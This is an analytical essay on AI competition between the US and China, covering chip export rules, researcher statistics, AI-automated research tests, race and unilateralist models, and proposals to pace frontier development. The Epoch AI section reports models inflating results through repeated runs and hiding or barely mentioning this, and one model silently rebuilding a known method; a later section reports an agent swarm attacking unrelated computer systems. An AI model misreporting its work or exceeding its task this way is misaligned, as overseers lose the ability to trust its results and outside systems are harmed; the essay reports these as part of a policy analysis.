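The United States loosened and then tightened its chip policy towards China during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May, BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies located outside China also need a licence for advanced chips, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained to its clients.

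Chinese developers could still rent chips that someone else owned. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

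By the estimates given earlier, Chinese developers rent about half as much computing power abroad as China has at home. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 for the same reason.

Longer intervals increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as the last. If a developer's models are L days behind at release and T days pass between them, its average lag is

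average lag = L + T/2

If Moonshot were 64 days behind at each release, as it was with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and released a model every six months, it would be about 155 days behind on average. With one release a year, the average would be about 247 days, and just before each release Moonshot would be 14 months behind. The increase would probably be larger in practice, because a model trained with less compute would also be weaker. Other Chinese developers might fill the gaps between Moonshot's releases, but the same rule applies to them.

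The rule is only weeks old, and nobody yet knows how many licences the government will grant. Some of the lost capacity may go to the leaders, since Asian data centre operators are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones.

### How many developers are independent

If Chinese developers depend on American chips and the outputs of American models, the number of good models overstates the number of independent developers. A single U.S. government decision or a better safeguard at Anthropic could then slow dozens of companies at once. This dependence would matter even more after the first AGI, because its developer might use it internally without selling access, leaving followers no outputs to learn from.

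People who expect the capacity to spread can reply that dependence only delays followers. By the calculation above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 15 months behind without distillation. If new chip rules cut its share to a thirtieth, the delay would be about 23 months. In both cases the developer would still arrive within two years of the leader, provided that methods kept improving at the same rate and became known outside the leading companies. If the first AGI is decades away, China may also make enough good chips of its own by then.

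The clearest evidence of independence would be a follower setting a new record on a broad test with private questions. Distillation alone is unlikely to produce this. Kimi K3's lead in website code and the perfect Olympiad scores of Huawei and Xiaohongshu are records of a kind, but each covers a narrow skill. An American company might have a better unreleased model, so a follower's record on a broad test would be more convincing if it stood for several months.

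The absence of such a record would prove little, because a fully independent developer with a tenth of the compute would probably still be behind. The lag during 2027 will be more informative. If American companies keep blocking distillation and the chip rule holds, but new Chinese models still arrive two or three months behind, the followers need the leaders less than Washington believes. If the lag at release grows to a year or more, much of their speed depended on American models' outputs or the restricted chips. It would be hard to tell which restriction slowed them more, because both tightened at about the same time.

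## What data on AI researchers show

More of the researchers who publish at the leading AI conference now work in China than in the United States, which was well ahead as recently as 2022. American chip rules and safeguards against distillation do little to reverse this, so Chinese developers may depend on the United States less for researchers than for any other input. The implications for AGI depend on whether the people who write conference papers can also train frontier models.

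### How analysts count researchers

Most counts of AI researchers use NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, set the standard method. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how the team drew a random sample of accepted papers, then used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to find where each author had studied and was working. The team recorded each author's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree. This is a rough substitute for nationality, since a Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American.

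MacroPolo sampled 175 papers with 675 authors from the 2019 conference and 186 papers with 867 authors from 2022. It gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, which matches the standard formula for 186 papers:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 186) ≈ 0.07

For 867 authors, the formula would give about 3 points. That would be too small, because co-authors often work in the same country, so they are not independent.

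Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, continued the series and covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. It uses career histories that authors entered themselves on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI tools processed the data and people checked the results. The Economist separately analyzed 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors.

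| Conference and sample | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Works in China | Works in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, 675 authors | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, 867 authors | 47% | not given | 28% | 42% |
| 2025, over 10,000 authors | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |
| 2025, almost 4,000 authors | 51% | 12% | 37% | not given |

The 2019 figures and the data on where researchers worked in 2022 come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the 47 percent figure comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Some of The Economist's results appear secondhand in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, and in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

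China's gains are much larger than the margins of error, but small differences in the table mean little. The Carnegie Endowment puts the American share of researchers in 2022 at 46 percent, while Sheehan and Zhuang put it at 42 percent. The two analyses of 2025 also differ by six percentage points on the share of authors who took their first degree in China. The Economist's margin of error should be only about four points, so part of the gap probably comes from the methods. The Carnegie sample includes only people whose full career history the team could trace, so it is not random, and its large size does not correct for this.

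In the Carnegie figures, roughly 96 percent of the researchers working in China took their first degree there, while about two-thirds of those working in the United States took theirs abroad. About 57 percent of all authors took a first degree in China, and 69 percent of those work there. They make up 39 percent of all authors, out of the 41 percent who work in China. Only 13 percent took a first degree in the United States. Although 89 percent of them stayed, they make up about 12 percent of all authors, out of the 34 percent who work in the country. The American supply of researchers therefore depends on immigration rules, which a government can change quickly.

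### Counting papers, first authors or everyone

China's lead shrinks or disappears when analysts divide credit for papers differently. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* describes an analysis of papers at ICLR 2026, another leading conference. When every institution on a paper received full credit, mainland China had about 44 percent of the total among the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32 percent. When institutions shared the credit for each paper, China had 28.1 percent and the United States 28.3 percent.

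The pattern is similar at NeurIPS. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts all authors by the country where they work, and a separate count covers only first authors, who usually do most of the work on a paper.

| Country | First authors | All authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 2,152 | 12,046 |
| United States | 1,810 | 9,058 |
| South Korea | 244 | 1,120 |
| United Kingdom | 230 | 1,044 |
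| Germany | 210 | 924 |
| Singapore | 157 | 777 |

China has 33 percent more authors than the United States but only 19 percent more first authors, which suggests that Chinese papers list more people. No other country comes close to either of them. Applying the formula for the effective number of developers to the top eight countries on Paper Copilot's list gives about three effective countries, compared with 2.3 for places that produced notable models. Researchers are therefore only slightly more spread out across countries than the models are.

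Broader counts favour China more. Digital Science, a research-data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports a study that found almost the same number in China, 52,000, but describes China as still catching up with the United States. Such totals depend heavily on who counts as an AI researcher.

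### Whether Chinese researchers stay in the United States

Chinese researchers at American institutions could take their know-how back to China. To see how many had, Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were completing doctorates or postdoctoral research.

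The ten who went to China had an unusually large effect. Two founded start-ups, two took senior roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which now trains some of the best open-weight models. A count of departures does not reflect the size of his effect, because it gives him the same weight as anyone else.

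The larger change is among researchers who never leave China. In 2019, 56 percent of authors with a Chinese first degree worked at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. The share working in China rose to 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the likely reasons are more AI jobs in China and tighter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students in science. The United States may become less welcoming still. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers need to work there.

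China has had less success in attracting foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes China's generous research grants and new visa for scientists. Even so, the United States had 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree for every researcher in China with an American one, down from 46 in 2022.

It is unclear whether American institutions are becoming more dependent on Chinese graduates. Their share of authors at American institutions was 27 percent in 2019 and 38 percent in 2022 according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Economist's analysis puts it at roughly 35 percent in 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment finds that the share rose four points between 2022 and 2025. The fall of about three points and the rise of four are both small enough to be sampling error.

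### Conference authors and frontier teams

These data count people who publish, and the leading American laboratories publish little about how they train their models. A researcher who joins Anthropic and stops writing papers drops out of the sample, so the American share can fall even while American companies are hiring. Google was the top institution in the 2022 study, but Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST took the first three places in 2025. Google may have fallen partly because its researchers published less, rather than because they left.

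Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still students, compared with around 30 percent in the West, according to City AM. If these proportions hold for the Carnegie sample, researchers in China who have finished their studies make up about 21 percent of all authors, and those in the United States about 24 percent. The United States would then still lead among more experienced researchers, although many of China's students will soon join that group.

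The limited public data on frontier teams does not match the conference data well. The Economist found that 15 percent of the people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That is less than half the share among conference authors at American institutions, even though counting any degree is a looser test. By contrast, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list.

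The number of people a frontier developer needs is also hard to establish. Epoch AI has to estimate staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic because reported figures are sporadic. DeepSeek is easier to study because its papers name their authors. In an update to an earlier study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 people across DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the V4 paper of April 2026, and found that only 31 appeared on all seven.

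DeepSeek's papers have 356 authors, so a few hundred people seem to be enough to follow closely behind the frontier. That number equals about 3 percent of the NeurIPS authors working in China, a third of those in South Korea and nearly half of the 743 in Canada. At least eight countries have more than 356 NeurIPS authors. However, a national team could not recruit a third of a country's researchers, and many researchers work on subjects that have little to do with training large models. DeepSeek also had thousands of chips and years of practice. Leading the frontier probably takes more people. Leicht's plan for a joint project among middle powers includes more than 3,000 technical and research staff, about nine times the number of DeepSeek authors.

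The DeepSeek data show that a strong follower no longer needs people with experience abroad for most of its team. Of the 271 authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145, or 53.5 percent, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. So had ten of the 31 people who were on every paper. The 80 authors who had spent time at American institutions were the most cited, with an average of 4,108 citations each, so experience in the United States still seems to matter at the top, though younger colleagues have had less time to collect citations.

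Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. This seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's findings because the two studies sampled different groups. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had helped write a Chinese company's papers, so their sample was bound to include many who had returned. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States, so their sample is the better guide to how many leave.

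### Middle powers that train researchers but lose them

India is the clearest case of a country that trains researchers who then work elsewhere. According to MacroPolo, nearly all authors with an Indian first degree worked abroad in 2019, and about four-fifths did in 2022. That decline is uncertain because a sample of 867 authors probably includes only a few dozen Indian graduates. India's share of top researchers has since fallen by two percentage points, and no Indian institution appeared in the Carnegie ranking in 2022 or 2025.

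Europe trains many researchers but keeps only 60 percent of them. ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of the ranking in 2025. Canada, where much of the early work on deep learning took place, declined as a country of origin between 2019 and 2022, but it still had more authors than Australia in 2025.

South Korea keeps 77 percent of the researchers it trains, second only to the United States, and KAIST rose from 15th to third among institutions. 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report on the Carnegie study, puts the country fourth overall. Singapore has two universities in the top twenty. At ICLR in 2026, the leading institutions of South Korea and Singapore together contributed about as much as the EU, according to AI World, which tracks AI research by country. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) also highlights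 a university in Abu Dhabi that the United Arab Emirates founded only in 2019.

These rankings are a poor guide to which middle power has the best developer. France has fewer NeurIPS authors than Australia and is not among the top eight countries, but it has Mistral, whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Singapore publishes far more research per person than France but has no comparable company. A government that wants its own AGI developer may gain more from persuading a dozen experienced people to start a company than from adding several hundred conference authors.

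A researcher's location also does not always show who controls their work. MacroPolo recorded both where an author worked and where the employer had its headquarters. A Tencent employee in California, for example, counted as working in the United States for a Chinese company. DeepMind's London staff count among Britain's 1,044 authors, although their employer is American.

If the first AGI is decades away, the number of students a country educates matters more than where today's top researchers work. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Top researchers are also less likely to work abroad. In 2022, 42 percent worked outside their home country, down from 55 percent in 2019. If that continues, countries that educate many researchers will gain on those that recruit them from abroad.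 China would gain most, and South Korea would gain more than the other middle powers.

### Whether AI can replace scarce researchers

A country short of researchers might try to use AI instead. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, though these are easier than inventing a new training method.

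Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI tested this. The team needed a recent human invention that the models could not have read about, and chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, cut off their internet access and told them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. The team then compared each result with SDPO's:

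share of the gain recovered = (model's method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

Sol recovered 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier techniques. The team put the figure at 15 percent after accounting for the extra time and excluding improvements due to luck. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

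Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Their records show that they knew the repetition would have this effect. Sol left the repeated runs out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A team using such models to do without skilled researchers would still need people skilled enough to catch this.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so, but neither model matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the team gave it the paper. So the models had trouble implementing good ideas as well as finding them.

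The test covers only one method. It may also be unfair to the models, because Epoch AI chose a paper whose method had worked, while most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same task and the same 3,000 GPU-hours. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases its conclusion on two case studies and notes that most tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to check. Prime Intellect, an American AI company, had models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. None found a fundamentally new method, though the best, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, did far better than the rest.

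For now, AI can reduce the number of researchers a developer needs more easily than it can replace the best ones. If AI does a share *s* of a team's work at negligible cost in time, each person can complete

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as much. At 80 percent, each person does the work of five, and about 70 people could do what took DeepSeek's 356. The remaining fifth of the work would include choosing what to try and judging whether a result is real, so those 70 would have to be very good. Their rivals could use AI in the same way, and Prime Intellect's results suggest that whoever has the best models would benefit most.

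This helps a country with a small number of experienced researchers, such as France, more than one that has money and chips but few people who have trained a large model, such as the United Arab Emirates. A shortage of researchers would matter much less once someone else had built AGI, because the AGI could do most of the research. The Emirates could then use that AGI to build their own, provided that the first developer sold them access and allowed its system to help a competitor.

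## Whether more developers make coordination harder

Every organisation that can build AGI has to decide how carefully to build it and when to release it. When more organisations can build it, more people make these decisions, and each organisation has more rivals to worry about. Two theoretical models suggest that this raises the risk of disaster. The main argument for having several developers is that a single one would have too much power.

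### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

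A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, the most capable team usually wins even if it is careful.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

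(ε/µ) × *s* × *e* = ε/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

Safety cannot go above 1, so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) if *en* is greater than µ, and zero otherwise. More teams mean more risk because each team is less likely to win by being careful, and so has less to lose by being careless.

The results change if teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones take small risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ, it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

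| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Additional teams usually increase the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge usually helps, and so does building trust between them.

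AI companies in 2026 are closest to the bottom row, because outsiders test each new AI model within days of its release. In that row, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two teams. More teams make a small gap more likely, but a thirtieth developer that is two years behind has almost no effect on the risk. The race model overstates the effect of such a developer because it draws every team's capability from the same range. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although customers may prefer a safer product. The modeled race ends when the first AI is built, so it doesn't cover developers that enter later.

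### The unilateralist's curse

Larger numbers can cause harm even without a race. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered *N* people who all want what is best for everyone and who could each take the same action. Each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is

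P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. It took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to decide in 1859 that a few rabbits would do little harm.

If each of *n* developers independently has a 1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model recklessly, the chance of at least one reckless release is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This is about 5 percent for five developers and 39 percent for fifty. The chance is also 39 percent if five developers each decide whether to release ten dangerous models, with a 1 percent risk each time, so the number of dangerous models matters as much as the number of companies. Unlike the race model, this formula applies to late entrants, since a developer that builds AGI years after the first can still release it recklessly.

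The formula assumes developers make their mistakes independently, which is only partly true. They read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar safety tests, so a flaw in a shared test could mislead all of them. Suppose each developer's 1 percent risk consists of a 0.5 percent chance of an error they all share and a 0.5 percent chance of an error of its own. The chance of at least one reckless release among fifty developers then falls from 39 to about 23 percent. If they shared every error, the chance would be 1 percent regardless of the number of developers, but if an error did occur, all fifty would make it.

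Competition can push the risk the other way. If a crowded field made each developer careless enough to double its chance to 2 percent, the figure for fifty developers would be 64 percent. Developers also differ greatly in the risk they pose. Most of the dozens that train general models today could not build anything dangerous enough to count, and one developer with a 20 percent chance of recklessness would add more risk than twenty with a 1 percent chance each.

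The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If each party has a 90 percent chance of ratifying, a treaty among five parties has a 59 percent chance of taking effect, while a treaty among fifty has about a 0.5 percent chance. An agreement to slow down AI therefore gets harder to reach as more parties must join, even if nearly all of them support it.

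One remedy is for each party to act only if its estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In an example where the errors are about as large as the usual differences in value, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two parties and 1 for four. Another remedy is to leave the decision to a law or an institution. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, summarises this as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that members can argue against a decision as long as they follow it.

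*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people often use the idea to stop someone else from doing something they consider harmful. The objection is fair, because the same mathematics makes useful actions more likely when many people can take them. Fifty developers are more likely than five to include one that publishes an important safety method or reports a danger that others would rather hide. But one reckless release of a sufficiently powerful system could outweigh many such benefits.

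### One project or several

Merging every AGI project into one would be the safest plan if only the number of developers mattered. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea for the United States and its allies, considering racing, security against theft and the concentration of power.

A merger would remove competition between Western companies, but Forethought thinks the gain might be modest. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and regulation could restrain companies without a merger. Competition also has some benefits, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

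Merging the American projects into one could either lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling compute could lengthen the lead, which the United States could use to slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large American project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to slow down later. A single project would be easier to protect from theft, but it would attract more serious attacks.

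A clearer drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. Few people outside it would have the expertise to notice misconduct, or to discover that someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them. The project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. It would also work closely with the US government. This would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control. Rules could limit the project's power, but it might ignore them once it was strong enough.

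Forethought's tentative best guess is that centralisation would be bad, though it considers the question very unclear. The guess depends partly on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) is below 10 percent, which it acknowledges is lower than many people's estimates. The guess could also be wrong if the government cannot secure or regulate several projects.

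One reply compares each project to a draw from an urn that holds mostly white balls and a few black ones, which represent catastrophes. Every additional project adds to the danger, however well the projects check one another, and with enough projects this can outweigh the danger of a monopoly. Suppose, for illustration, that each project has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a project with no rivals also has a 5 percent chance of leading to a seizure of power. The total risk with one project is about 6 percent. If having several projects removed the danger of a seizure of power, five would be about as safe as one, with a total risk of about 5 percent, but ten would carry a risk of nearly 10 percent.

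The comparison also assumes that a merged project makes only one draw. If it trained as many dangerous models as the separate companies would have, the merger would help only by making each draw safer, for instance by removing the pressure to release models quickly. The urn is therefore a better argument against having dozens of AGI developers than for replacing three American companies with one.

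Forethought suggests some arrangements between these extremes. A central project could do only pretraining and safety testing, then give private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Alternatively, companies could continue separately but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

### The July statement and Amodei's essays

People inside the leading companies have begun asking for a way to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published in July, warns that automated AI research could develop capabilities faster than people can understand or control them. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical tools and rules that countries would need to control the pace of that research. The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI, Kaplan of Anthropic and the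 chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. According to Willison, the number of signatories later reached 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever of SSI.

The statement asks for the ability to brake but does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out. It says companies and countries need help because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped.

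In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought an extra year or two to work on safety before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

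The plan has three steps, each needing more participants than the one before. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some of this is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

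In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and auditing, and host embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also argues that carefully built AI is one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a reckless late entrant would do less damage in a world that already had good defences.

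Amodei wants the United States to talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls. As a first step, the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Amodei also supports three American bills that would tighten chip controls. Chinese state media reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by People's Daily, quoted an expert who called the essay's language about China "hostile" and "groundless".

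Criticism of this position also comes from the United States. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the country cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei does not fully support his claim that a Chinese lead is a grave danger. Military domination also depends on factories, energy and alliances, so a slightly better model would not automatically produce it. And if AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, the United States might not be able to control it either.

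Open-weight developers are hard to fit into any of these plans. The July statement does not mention them. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A crackdown would slow developers that train on the outputs of American models, but it would not restrict a developer that builds its model independently and publishes the weights. If that developer released a strong model, every company that had agreed to slow down would face rivals with a free copy of it.

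### OpenAI's proposed common limits

OpenAI's proposal is more specific about what companies would agree to. In November Pachocki suggested "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model was already near 0.73. At the recent rate of decline, 0.156 a year, the company would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks and 0.68 in under four months.

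Developers can share a limit on training loss only if they measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 730, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first has a loss per token of 0.73 and the second 0.584, so the second seems much closer to the limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy to make.

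Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, and Pachocki's proposal does not name an auditor.

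The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that pretraining is only part of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit on loss would have allowed nearly all the progress in between, including the first reasoning models. GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

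Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but he also listed drawbacks. A limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also keep finding better training methods while the limit was in place. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If a company left the agreement or the limit was relaxed, it could improve very quickly, and others might steal the unused methods before then. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because delay is useful and companies could amend a weak standard later, but they would like it to restrict the search for new methods too.

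An alternative is to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for deciding which work counts toward such a limit. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. This approach would slow the discovery of new methods as well as the training of new models, but someone would have to inspect what each company does with its chips.

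### Whether companies can pace themselves

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing manifestos by technology executives, objects to letting companies design these rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, and accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was leading the AI race and preparing to go public. He expects the company to revise its proposals if they hinder it.

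Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that the threat of large fines makes the system work. Karpf also argues that evaluators paid a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there, while those paid the same as employees will depend on the company's funders. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

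METR's assessment of Anthropic supports part of this criticism, because the company could redact any non-public information it chose. But METR disclosed the redactions and still published its main conclusions. That is more independence than Karpf's comparison suggests, though METR might lose it if a finding threatened a major product launch. In his September essay, Amodei also asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and his November outline would make them a legal requirement. That would answer some of the objection if Congress passed it and someone other than the companies enforced it.

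Competition law also makes coordination difficult, because antitrust authorities are supposed to prevent agreements among a few leading companies to slow their products down. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A small group of developers can reach an agreement more easily, but they can also more easily use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or newcomers out. Having a public body set the limits would reduce this danger.

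### How long a pause could last

Any agreement that leaves out some capable developers can last only until one of them catches up, unless its members are willing to lose their lead. Suppose that the leaders stop completely and an outside follower is three months behind. If the follower is fully independent, it continues at its usual speed and draws level in about three months. If it depends on the leaders' published methods, models or chips, it slows down when they stop. With a lag of L months and a follower that moves at a fraction *r* of its former speed, the pause lasts

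T = L / *r*

| Follower's speed during the pause | Three months behind | Eight months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double, because it has stolen the leaders' unused methods | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| Unchanged, because it is independent | 3 months | 8 months |
| Half | 6 months | 16 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 32 months |

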